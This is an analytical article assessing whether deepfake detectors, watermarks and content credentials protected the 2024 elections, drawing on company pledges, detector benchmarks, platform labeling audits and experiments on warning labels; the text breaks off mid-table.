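# The claim that detection and watermarking would neutralize election deepfakes

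## What was promised before the 2024 elections, and how the tools work

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI to appear to show something real. In elections, the worry is that a deepfake will make a candidate seem to say something they never said, or an official seem to announce the wrong polling day. The Munich Security Conference (2024), an annual gathering of political leaders and security officials, counted more than four billion people in over 40 countries who were due to vote in 2024. By then, cloning a voice took no particular skill. That January, just before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of residents answered calls in which an imitation of President Biden told them not to vote in it. State investigators estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, according to testimony from an April 2024 hearing printed in the Senate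 Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025).

Technology companies, legislators and a few start-ups proposed three technical remedies: software that detects fakes, watermarks hidden inside them, and signed records of where a file came from. The strong form of the claim is that these tools would neutralize the threat. Whether they did is a separate question from how much harm deepfakes caused in 2024, since an election can go undisturbed because few people made fakes or few voters believed them, rather than because the tools worked.

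### How the tools work

A detector is a program that examines a file and estimates how likely it is that AI made it. Developers train it on a large set of examples labelled as genuine or AI-made, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its scores separate the two groups. It learns statistical traces, such as odd regularities in the frequencies of an image or in how points on a face move. Voice recordings are converted into a coloured graph of the sound, which the program examines as a kind of picture. Because a new generator may leave traces that no earlier example contained, developers must constantly update the examples. Rijul Gupta, whose company Deep Media sells detection, told the senators that the company builds its own generators and keeps them private, solely to have new fakes to train on.

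A detector produces a score. Ben Colman of Reality Defender, another vendor, spoke of being 95 percent confident about one file and 62 percent about the next, and of treating the result as one signal among many. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also produces more false positives, which are genuine files labeled fake. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that knowing a file is AI-made does not usually establish where it came from. Nor does it show whether the file is a deception, satire, or a candidate's own speech dubbed into a second language.

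A watermark is a trace that the company running the generator plants on purpose. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft technical report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes an encoder that changes a file's data too slightly for a person to see or hear, and a decoder that later recovers the hidden signal, even from an altered copy. In SynthID-Image, Google's system, the encoder works on the finished picture, so it can serve any generator. The hidden signal can also carry a few bits of information about the file's origin. Designers have to balance how little the mark disturbs the picture, how much cropping and compression it survives, and how much information it holds. Gowal and colleagues, whose SynthID-Image had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, regard perfect security as impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

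A decoder finds only the kind of watermark it was designed for, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a file is genuine. The file may come from another company's generator, or from an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) whose user left out the marking step. Fakes can also be made without AI. Senator Amy Klobuchar described one at the hearing, a real photograph of a 2022 rally with "Defund the Police" signs pasted in, which took about a day to get taken down. An attacker can also try to forge a watermark onto a real photograph to make it look synthetic.

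Content credentials are a record attached to a file, whereas a watermark is embedded in the picture or sound itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded, publishes the technical standard. A camera, editing program or AI generator first lists when the file was created, with what tool, what edits followed and whether AI was used. It then computes a hash of the content, a short string that changes if even one pixel does. It signs the list and the hash together with a private cryptographic key and attaches the signed bundle as metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture. Later, the viewer's application recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. It shows a badge if all three checks pass.

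This establishes who signed the record and that nobody has tampered with it since, but it is "not proof that the content is true", as Young and colleagues write. A campaign could sign an advertisement full of falsehoods and the badge would still be valid. The absence of a credential is also hard to interpret. On its explainer page, C2PA asks whether to distrust media that has none and begins its answer with "Maybe". Using credentials is optional, and metadata comes off easily, often by accident. The standard's remedy for lost metadata is to pair the record with a watermark or a fingerprint of the file, so that software can look up the record in online storage.

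Credentials work better against a different problem, which Gupta called a bigger threat than the fakes themselves. Once any recording could be a deepfake, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake, and the benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. A campaign that signs its own footage can answer such a denial. But the recording a politician would most like to disown was probably made by a bystander whose phone didn't sign it.

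### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The fifth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to develop robust provenance systems, watermarking, or both for AI-made sound and pictures, plus tools to check whether a file came from the company's own system. In the bolder preamble, the administration wrote that companies have a duty to earn trust, which means "making it easy for users to tell" whether material is original, altered or AI-made. An official repeated the word "easy" to reporters, and the AFP news agency, in The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023), discussed the pledge in the context of the approaching presidential election.

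The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then released, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the benchmark for images. The promise to mark content applied only to systems introduced after a company had its watermark ready, and there was no deadline for that. Generators already in circulation were not covered. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, observed in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement included no way to hold the companies to their commitments.

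By September the approaching elections had become an argument for watermarking in particular. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, told reporters after a closed meeting with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and others on 13 September that much needed doing, but that watermarking had "a quicker timetable maybe than some of the others" (Warburton and Singh, 2023, *US Senator Schumer*, Reuters). The remark does not cover how well a watermark would work against someone determined to avoid it.

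Microsoft followed on 7 November with Content Credentials as a Service, a tool for political campaigns to sign their own images and videos. Smith and Hutson wrote in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* that the credentials would travel with the content, "creating a permanent record and context wherever it's published". That is probably the most sweeping technical promise any of the large companies made, and it is hard to reconcile with the underlying standard, since C2PA concedes that people can remove the metadata. Smith and Hutson also called these records "watermarking credentials", but they are not watermarks in the sense used here. People often confused the two at the time, and the difference matters because a record stored alongside a picture is much easier to lose than a signal embedded in it. The service also had a limit that the announcement did not hide. It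 let a campaign vouch for its own material but did nothing to mark a fake that an opponent made with other software.

OpenAI (2024) published its election plan in January 2024. The company had added C2PA credentials to images from its generator DALL·E 3 and was testing a classifier that detects only DALL·E images and had shown "promising early results" in internal tests. It wrote that better information about an image's origin "can empower voters" to judge the image with confidence. OpenAI also had DALL·E decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. This safeguard differs from the three tools because it prevents fakes from being made rather than detecting or labeling them, so its effects have to be assessed separately.

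The most public promise came on 16 February 2024, when 20 companies announced the AI Elections Accord in Munich. They included makers of generators, such as OpenAI, Stability AI and the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs, and owners of large platforms, such as Meta, Google, TikTok and X. A year later, Just Security, a law and policy journal, counted 27 signatories. The accord's text, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively fake candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that misinform people about when, where and how to vote. It excludes research models and products mainly for business customers.

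The accord lists seven goals, ranging from prevention, provenance and detection to response and public education, and eight commitments for the rest of 2024. The commitments are cautiously worded. Companies would be "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI content, "as appropriate". They would be "seeking to detect" deceptive material on their platforms and "seeking to appropriately address" what they found, which could mean a policy or a contextual note and did not require removal. The platform commitments did not cover phone calls, so the New Hampshire robocall would have come under the accord only through whoever supplied the voice. Senator Richard Blumenthal understood that to be ElevenLabs, according to the transcript published by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*.

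The signatories supported new detection and marking methods "with the understanding that all such solutions have limitations", and they acknowledged that no combination of metadata, watermarks and classifiers could fully remove the risk. On the day of the signing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Meeting the moment* (2024) that provenance "is not sufficient by itself", because bad actors can strip it out. Three months earlier, Microsoft had described the same provenance records as permanent. That spring, in *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* (2024), Microsoft conceded that credentials "alone are not a panacea", but also assured readers that people who see valid ones "can be certain" which newsroom, campaign or party released the content.

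### Who made the strong claim

None of these companies or officials said outright that detection and watermarking would neutralize election deepfakes. The closest statement on record from a detection vendor came at the Senate hearing of 16 April 2024, from Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and tools for detecting them. He told the subcommittee that if platforms used watermarking or deepfake detection, it "will instantly tell the consumer whether something is real or fake", and nobody would have to wait for a correction while a fake spread. He called watermarking "a readily available solution" for audio, said the marks were very difficult to remove, and said his company's detector was 98 percent accurate.

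Even this statement depends on platforms adopting the tools, which Ahmed wanted them to be required to do. It also concerns only what a consumer can find out, not what a voter ends up believing. Gupta came close to promising a fix, telling the senators that "solutions to this exist" and offering to show them how to solve the deepfake problem. Yet he wanted metadata, watermarks, detection and more used together, with government, platforms and journalists taking part, and he thought watermarking on its own "really doesn't solve that much of a problem". Colman was the most guarded of the three. He argued that watermarks and signatures presuppose that everyone follows the same rules, and "bad actors, by definition" do not. His own method could offer only probabilities, and he did not think any single solution was ever 100 percent.

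All three men were selling detection tools. Ahmed, whose company had built both a detector and a watermark, voiced no doubts about either. Colman, whose company did not use watermarks, mainly doubted watermarks, and Gupta doubted any tool used alone. The strong claim is better understood as an impression created by several sources: an administration that promised to make it easy, a Senate leader who singled out the quick fix, and a vendor who said "instantly". The accord's signatories explicitly declined, late in the text, to give a guarantee, so it would be unfair to hold them to one. The impression is still worth testing because legislators were relying on it to decide what to require.

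### What would have to hold

For the tools to defuse a given fake, it has to pass through a chain of events, and the strong claim needs every link.

1. The fake carries a mark, or a detector can recognise it without one. A forger who picks an unmarked generator removes the first possibility and leaves everything to the second.
2. The signal survives sharing. Platforms compress and resize what people upload, users take screenshots, and metadata in particular tends to disappear on the way.
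3. The platform reads the signal and acts on it. Colman argued that this would be just one more check at upload, next to the existing ones for violence and copyrighted music, but a platform has to choose to run it.
4. The voter sees a label in time. Colman warned that a report calling something a deepfake comes too late once the fake has spread widely, and Klobuchar doubted that people would even notice "a little label".
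5. The label changes what the voter believes. Someone who reads it may distrust the platform, or may feel that the clip captures the candidate well enough whether or not it is real.

The links' success rates multiply. If, for illustration, each link held four times in five, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold for about one fake in three. A platform can skip the label by deleting the file, but it still has to recognise the fake and get to it early. A newsroom can also run a detector itself and publish a correction. TrueMedia.org, a non-profit, offered journalists a free detector for this purpose in 2024. The correction still has to reach the people who saw the fake, and they have to believe it.

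## How well detectors did on fakes that circulated in 2024

TrueMedia.org, founded by University of Washington computer scientist Oren Etzioni, ran a deepfake detection service during the 2024 campaigns. It opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to everyone in September. Users pasted in a social media link or uploaded a file, and the service combined the scores of several detectors with the judgment of human analysts. TrueMedia.org reported its own accuracy as about 90 percent.

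TrueMedia.org had checked more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips by the time it announced its closure in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). The only reason it gave was that it considered its mission accomplished with the US election. Cost was probably also a factor, since commercial vendors charged for every query and the team could not afford to run all of the vendors' models on its full test set. TrueMedia.org open-sourced its technology, and Georgetown University later revived the service.

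### The test set

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence there is on how detectors coped with the fakes of 2024. Its test set consists of files that people had come across and doubted. Some were submitted by TrueMedia.org's users, on the site or through a bot on X, and others came from X posts that the platform's Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated. Most earlier test sets were made in laboratories, where researchers ran a few face-swapping programs over real videos, often of paid people sitting in fixed positions. The 2024 set contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages, though nearly four-fifths of it is in English. It excludes images and videos without a photorealistic face, so a fake picture of an empty polling station on fire would have been left out.

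Three experienced labelers and four research interns decided which files were fake. They ran reverse image searches, looked for full-length originals, read fact-checkers such as Snopes, and checked for signs like merged fingers or lips out of sync with the sound. They discarded any file they could not classify. When the team's lead rechecked a tenth of the files, the second label differed from the first for 7 percent of videos, 8 percent of audio and 9 percent of images, mostly because one of the two people had answered "unknown". The researchers inferred that a good detector should reach at least 90 percent accuracy. That benchmark is less firm than it seems, because it reflects how often trained people agreed rather than how often they were right, and those people could search the web while most detectors have only the file.

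A skilled impersonator can sound like a cloned voice, and the team sometimes had no original recording to show whether a clip was fake. In those cases, they labeled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors scored it as probably fake and something else about it was suspicious. This probably inflated the commercial detectors' results on audio, because the labels they were tested against depended partly on detectors of the same kind.

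### How the detectors scored

Recall is the share of fakes that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged files that are fake. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging a file. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold, because it is the area under a plot of recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

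Chandra and colleagues first tried nine free, open-source detectors, three for each medium. On the test sets in their original publications, these had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00. On the 2024 files the range was 0.43 to 0.63. The best of the video detectors, GenConViT, fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and an audio detector called AASIST went from a perfect score to 0.43, slightly worse than tossing a coin. (The researchers' abstract puts the average fall for video at 50 percent, and later papers repeat the figure, but their table works out at about 41.)

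Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a detector works. An image detector called UFD labeled 99.9 percent of the fakes as fake, but it also labeled 99 percent of the genuine pictures as fake. Its accuracy was still 63 percent because about 61 percent of the images were fakes.

Commercial products did much better. Seven suppliers (Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop, AI or Not, Hiya, Fraunhofer and Sensity AI) provided 22 models, all current as of December 2024. The team ran all of them on a sample, then the best two for each medium on the whole set. The top model in each medium scored as follows.

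| Medium | Accuracy | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Audio | 89% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Images | 82% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The best image model was almost never wrong when it flagged a picture, but it missed nearly three fakes in ten. The best video model missed almost one fake in four, and almost one in four of the clips it flagged were genuine. None of the 22 models reached 90 percent accuracy. Resemble AI, whose chief executive had claimed 98 percent, was not among the seven suppliers, so the benchmark can't directly disprove his claim, but the results give no reason to think that figure is typical.

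The test was harder than everyday material because people tended to submit files they could not judge for themselves. But the results also look better because the team excluded from each model's score any file on which the model failed to produce an answer, and because the table shows only the top performers. A newsroom choosing a product in 2024 could not have used the table to identify those performers, because the vendors' contracts kept the results anonymous.

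### What caused the errors

The main problem was old training data. Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on 60 percent of the new files and tested them on the rest. GenConViT rose to 75 percent accuracy on video and the audio detector P3 to 86 percent, both within three points of the best commercial product. The researchers suspect that the vendors' advantage comes mostly from newer and better-chosen training examples, such as those Deep Media makes with its own generators. A detector can also be highly accurate on only a narrow range of fakes. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its classifier recognized 98.8 percent of images from DALL·E 3 but did worse on images from other companies' generators.

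Retraining did not fix all of the detectors' weaknesses. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that a fake is fake throughout and that the forgery is in the face. When a clip mixed altered faces with real ones, accuracy was 31 percent lower than on other videos before retraining and still 17 percent lower afterwards. When the forger had changed an object, a place or a body, the gap grew with retraining, from 17 to 35 percent. For videos generated entirely by tools like OpenAI's Sora, accuracy was 21 percent lower at first and only 5 percent lower once the detectors had trained on similar clips. A forger may therefore be more likely to escape detection by lightly editing real footage than by generating a whole video.

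Background music lowered the retrained audio detectors' accuracy by about 18 percent and raised the share of fakes they missed by 26 percent. Adding music is a common step in making a fake and takes no skill. Speech in languages other than English lowered accuracy by about 7 percent. That gap is modest, but it affects electorates that already have fewer fact-checkers. Text laid over a picture, as in political memes, lowered the image detectors' accuracy by 9 percent. Many of the remaining errors had no cause that a person could see or hear.

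### What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

About half the videos in the test set were fake. The share among all uploads to a platform is surely far smaller, so at the same recall and false positive rate, a flag there is less likely to be correct. If *b* is the base rate (the share of videos that are fake), *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

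Chandra and colleagues do not report *f* for the best commercial video model, but it can be calculated from their other figures. The set held 964 fake videos and 1,072 genuine ones. A recall of 0.77 means the model caught about 742 fakes, and a precision of 0.77 means it also flagged about 222 genuine clips, or 21 percent of the genuine clips. These counts give the reported accuracy of 78 percent.

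If 100 of every 10,000 uploaded videos were fake, the model would catch 77 of them and also flag about 2,080 genuine videos. Fewer than 4 in 100 flagged videos would be fake.

That is too harsh if ordinary clips are easier to recognize as genuine than the puzzling ones people sent to TrueMedia.org. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the false flags drop to 99, and 44 percent of all flags are right. A platform can't assume the lower rate, but it can reach it by raising the threshold, which also lowers recall. Miyachi and Uys (2026) measured this drop in recall in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. Both work for BitMind, a detection vendor, and they tested their own product on the benchmark's videos. Its AUC of 0.82 was a little above the best commercial result of 2024. With the threshold set so that only 1 percent of genuine clips were flagged, it caught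 24 percent of the fakes.

| Case, per 10,000 files with 100 fakes | Fakes caught | Genuine files flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2024 video model, as tested | 77 | about 2,080 | under 4% |
| Same recall, if only 1% of genuine videos set it off | 77 | 99 | 44% |
| BitMind's 2026 video model at a strict threshold | 24 | 99 | 20% |
| Best 2024 image model, as tested | 71 | about 110 | about 40% |

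The image figures are much better, because a precision of 0.99 on that set implies a false positive rate of only about 1 percent. (The published precision is rounded, so the 40 percent could be off by ten points or more either way.)

A detector can still help a fact-checker who already has a reason to doubt a clip. Nearly half of the videos that reached TrueMedia.org and that the team could classify as real or fake were fake, and at that base rate 77 percent of the best model's flags were right. Half of its flags would still be right if only about one video in five were fake. A detector would help less with the routine check at upload that Colman proposed. A platform could use flags to choose what human reviewers look at, but in the first row of the table, reviewers would have to go through more than 2,100 videos to find 77 fakes, and they would never see 23 others.

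There is also some reason to doubt that ordinary files are much easier. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve open-source image detectors on 9,115 genuine smartphone photos. They set each detector's threshold where the percentage of fakes it missed equaled the percentage of genuine images it wrongly flagged. When they set the thresholds using older synthetic images, one detector, UFD, flagged 0.2 percent of the phone photos. When they used a 2026 collection of AI images, it flagged 39 percent of the same photos, and the rates across all twelve detectors ranged from 17 to 91 percent. This is partly a result of the method, because the rule forces a high false alarm rate on any weak detector, and none of the twelve had an AUC above 0.624 on the 2026 images. The study also tested no commercial detectors and included almost no phones released after 2020. It does show that a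 low advertised false positive rate means little without knowing which images the vendor used to set the threshold.

### Detectors since 2024

Free detectors have caught up with the commercial results of 2024, at least on images. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) returned to UFD's approach, which puts a simple classifier on top of a standard image-recognition network. They retrained whole networks on 60 percent of the TrueMedia.org images, with more careful settings, and reached 81 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.89 on the rest. Always answering "fake" would have scored 61 percent accuracy. When set to flag no genuine pictures, their best model still caught over 30 percent of the fakes. However, it had trained on images from the same collection and year, an advantage no detector has against next year's fakes.

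For commercial tools the most relevant audit is by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, who tested them in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political fakes and suspected fakes that had circulated, mainly in the United States. Accuracy on images ran from 49 percent for Illuminarty to 94 percent for Reality Defender. Four of the nine image tools scored below 65 percent, in a market where several companies advertise more than 98. On video, Incode scored 77 percent, AI or Not 75 and Hive 45. Always answering "fake" would have beaten all three, with 82 percent. Hive's video tool passed about two-thirds of the fakes as genuine. (Lin and colleagues' prose has the error running the other way, but their numbers fit only this reading.)

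These accuracies need the same caution as UFD's. The collection is mostly fakes, with only about 32 genuine images and as many genuine videos, far too few to estimate a false positive rate reliably. Incode's image tool was 91 percent accurate, but its AUC was 0.53, which means its scores barely separated fake images from genuine ones. The collection also counts crude edits and memes as fakes. A tool built to find AI output may reasonably leave some of those unflagged, though they can still mislead voters.

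Four image tools in the audit had an AUC above 0.94, including Hive's, whose accuracy was only 84 percent. Their scores ranked fakes above genuine images quite reliably, but their thresholds caused some avoidable errors. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of 36 commercial, chatbot and open-source image detectors, found the same fault in a number of otherwise strong models. A vendor can easily change a threshold, but choosing the right one is harder because it depends on the base rate of fakes and on which kind of mistake is worse, and an ordinary user knows neither. The three commercial video tools ranked fakes less reliably, and none had an AUC above 0.78.

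Detectors also need constant replacement. Miyachi and Uys compared versions of BitMind's system on clips from newer video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The November 2025 version, which had not trained on those generators' output, had an AUC of 0.86. The April 2026 version had trained on it and reached 0.94. They also ran the April version on fakes that people made for BitMind's own competition in June and July, and it flagged 92 percent of the images and 80 percent of the videos. That is a good result for material more than two months newer than the detector, but the company was testing its own product, and the test included no genuine files, so it could not measure false alarms.

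Most voters will never use a specialist detector, but many could ask a chatbot. In Lin and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 separated fake from genuine political images about as well as the best commercial detectors, with an AUC of 0.97, and did better than any of them on video, with 0.85. It still judged 18 percent of the fake images and 37 percent of the fake videos to be genuine. Lin and colleagues think such models benefit from looking things up online. The fakes in their database were well known and often had a published fact-check, which a fake that appeared an hour ago would not have. Chatbots did worse in other tests. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found in 2026 that most could not identify AI-made media, even their own. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six AI models on pictures of faces, and the best, GPT-5.2, averaged 79 percent accuracy. Faces made with Google's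 Gemini 3 were the hardest, and the six models recognized them as AI-made only 50.4 percent of the time on average.

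## What happened to watermarks and credentials after upload, and what labels do to viewers

Suppose that during the 2024 campaign someone had used ChatGPT to make a realistic picture of a flooded polling station and posted it to keep people from voting. The image would have had a content credential, a signed record naming the generator, but would probably have lost it on upload. In early 2024, OpenAI said on its help site that such metadata was "not a silver bullet" and that most social media platforms removed it from uploaded images, according to VentureBeat. Taking a screenshot removes it too. In a case study for Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024), OpenAI wrote that even unsophisticated people could easily evade the metadata methods then in use.

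Whether the credential reaches a voter therefore depends mostly on platforms that had no part in making the picture. Makanju (2024), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote to Senator Mark Warner that May that the effectiveness of these techniques may depend on their availability across platforms. OpenAI also said in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that platforms and others who handle files would need to help retain the metadata.

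A platform can also keep a record and fail to read it, because companies mark their files differently. Meta's generator uses an older metadata field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. In March 2026 tests summarized by the IPTC, Instagram recognized some of these images as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest detected the C2PA record on OpenAI's images but not the one on Google's. Some platforms read the record but show viewers nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that platforms sometimes use the data only internally.

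A watermark can survive a screenshot, which is why OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID to its images in May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents watermarks and credentials as complements, since credentials hold more information and watermarks last longer. The company also opened a public tool for checking images. Neither the watermark nor the tool existed for ChatGPT's images in 2024. A negative result from the tool still doesn't rule out that an image was AI-generated, according to OpenAI's help page. Watermarks can also be removed deliberately, and a University of Maryland team stripped the vast majority of those it tested, according to the Washington Examiner's *Digital detection tools struggle to identify AI-generated content, Mozilla analysis finds*.

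### How often platforms labeled marked files

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), journalists made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed a notice, and viewers had to click to find it in the video's description. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

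Indicator's October 2025 audit used a much larger sample than one video. Over three weeks, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only content made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labeling was a work in progress.

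Labeling had improved somewhat by March 2026, when Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved. Whether a post was labeled depended on the combination of generator, upload device and platform, in ways no ordinary user could have predicted.

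These are close to best-case figures for marking, because the testers used mainstream generators and were not trying to fool anyone. Someone spreading an election fake would have good reason to use a generator that doesn't mark its output, or to remove the mark. The audits also came after the 2024 elections, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test at the time. Labeling was probably no better then, since four of the five platforms were still improving in 2026. The audits counted only labels, so they can't show how often a platform would have deleted a harmful fake or attached a fact-check to it.

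### Objections to marking, and the replies

Audits of this kind leave out fakes that never had a mark, including any made with an open-weight model whose user skipped the marking. Defenders can reply that most casual users rely on the large services, which do mark their output. Florian Kerschbaum, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Waterloo's *The promise of watermarking AI content*, offers a more modest defense, that watermarking may help to label benign uses, since the creator has to cooperate. That helps platforms tell people which pictures are synthetic, but it does little to protect elections, because the worrying fakes come from people who don't want to cooperate.

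The large services don't mark everything either. The Washington Post found that the version of Sora offered to software developers added neither the visible logo nor the credentials. A more ambitious approach is to build the watermark into the model, so that downloaded copies still have it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, researchers have shown that this can work for open-source text models, with marks that could survive some editing of the output. That result doesn't directly apply to election deepfakes, which are pictures, video and sound.

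Phone calls are a separate gap, which the New Hampshire robocall exposed in January 2024. A call delivers no file for a credential to accompany. The best alternative is a watermark in the sound itself. OpenAI put one into Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model it had released only to a small group, and since July 2026 it has added SynthID to supported audio from its tools. Its public checker now accepts audio files, so someone who already suspected a call and had recorded it could test the recording, but the checker recognizes only OpenAI's audio. OpenAI doesn't say whether the watermark survives transmission over a phone line.

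Critics also complained that there was no common standard, but the companies had a decent answer. In February 2024 Meta announced that it would label AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and other large companies were backing C2PA. MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech's watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024) described these moves as encouraging. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI now sit on C2PA's steering committee. But joining a standard is easier than implementing it. In March 2026, two years after its announcement, Meta still did not appear to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai. Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" but lacked the will.

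Marking genuine material is more promising than marking fakes, because a newsroom or campaign wants its mark to survive, while a forger wants to remove it. The cryptography also suits this use, since, as OpenAI pointed out in 2024, people can remove a credential but cannot easily fake or alter one. Young and colleagues propose making cameras and phones harder to tamper with by using secure enclaves, walled-off parts of a chip where a device can keep its signing keys.

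Credentials could lead people to distrust media that lacks them. Makanju told Warner that people might come to expect credentials on audiovisual media, and meant this as good news. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at Britain's Open University, told The Washington Post that the same prospect was a potential dystopia in which people must mistrust every photograph until someone authenticates it. This would harm people whose devices don't sign what they record, including some of the people that WITNESS (2023), a human rights organization, helps to use video in defense of their rights.

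### What the signatories of the accord reported

The AI Elections Accord committed companies to work on marking, detection and labeling, but it set up no audit. The closest equivalent is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published a year after the signing. The reviewers used three occasions when the 27 signatories could report their progress: a letter from Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and the center's own request in December. They compared each answer with the accord's eight commitments and gave every commitment one of three ratings: met, partly met, and not met or not reported.

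About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, the reports covered an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded every time. Some answers gave little detail. X, for instance, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific mechanism.

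These figures measure what companies reported, not the share of promises they kept. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) states in its appendix on method that the reviewers accepted the companies' claims as truthful and did not check them against outside evidence. Some promises rated "met" may therefore not have been kept. Some rated "not met" may have been, because 65.5 percent of those ratings went to companies that had filed no report, regardless of what they had done. The review also had no figures on how many election fakes the companies found or labeled, or how quickly, and the accord had not called for any.

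Legislators have since made some of this compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires labels on publicly available AI-made media, deepfakes in particular, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, gave August 2026 as the scheduled start. In October 2026 OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU, citing the act. A California law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms to make "conspicuously available" any information indicating that AI generated or altered content, which addresses the failure The Washington Post found. Neither requirement applied during the 2024 campaigns.

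### Whether a label changes what people believe

A law can require a visible label but can't determine how viewers respond to it. In an assessment of marking methods, Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, rated the overall fitness of visible labels as "low", partly because they rely so heavily on the viewer's perception. It rated machine-readable marks as "fair". Experiments have found somewhat better results for visible labels.

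*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of ordinary labels. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total, each person saw one post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-made and misleading. Some saw the post with a label and others without. After a task meant to distract them from the post, they rated how much they believed its claim. Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. This is a small effect, which would move a typical person from the middle of the group to around the 40th percentile.

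In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half as much as "manipulated" (0.27). "AI-generated" had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post. The drops were 0.04 and 0.07, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is awkward for platforms because a watermark or credential can automatically justify the label "AI-generated", but somebody has to check the claim before a platform can call a picture misleading.

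A video of someone confessing is a harder case. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) told participants about a fictional local official and showed them a clip in which the official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the specific video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a genuine recording in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. The table gives the share of people in the second experiment who judged the official guilty because of what they saw in the video.

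| What people saw | Judged guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86% (32 of 37) |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47% (16 of 34) |
| Control video, confession inaudible | 10% (5 of 48) |

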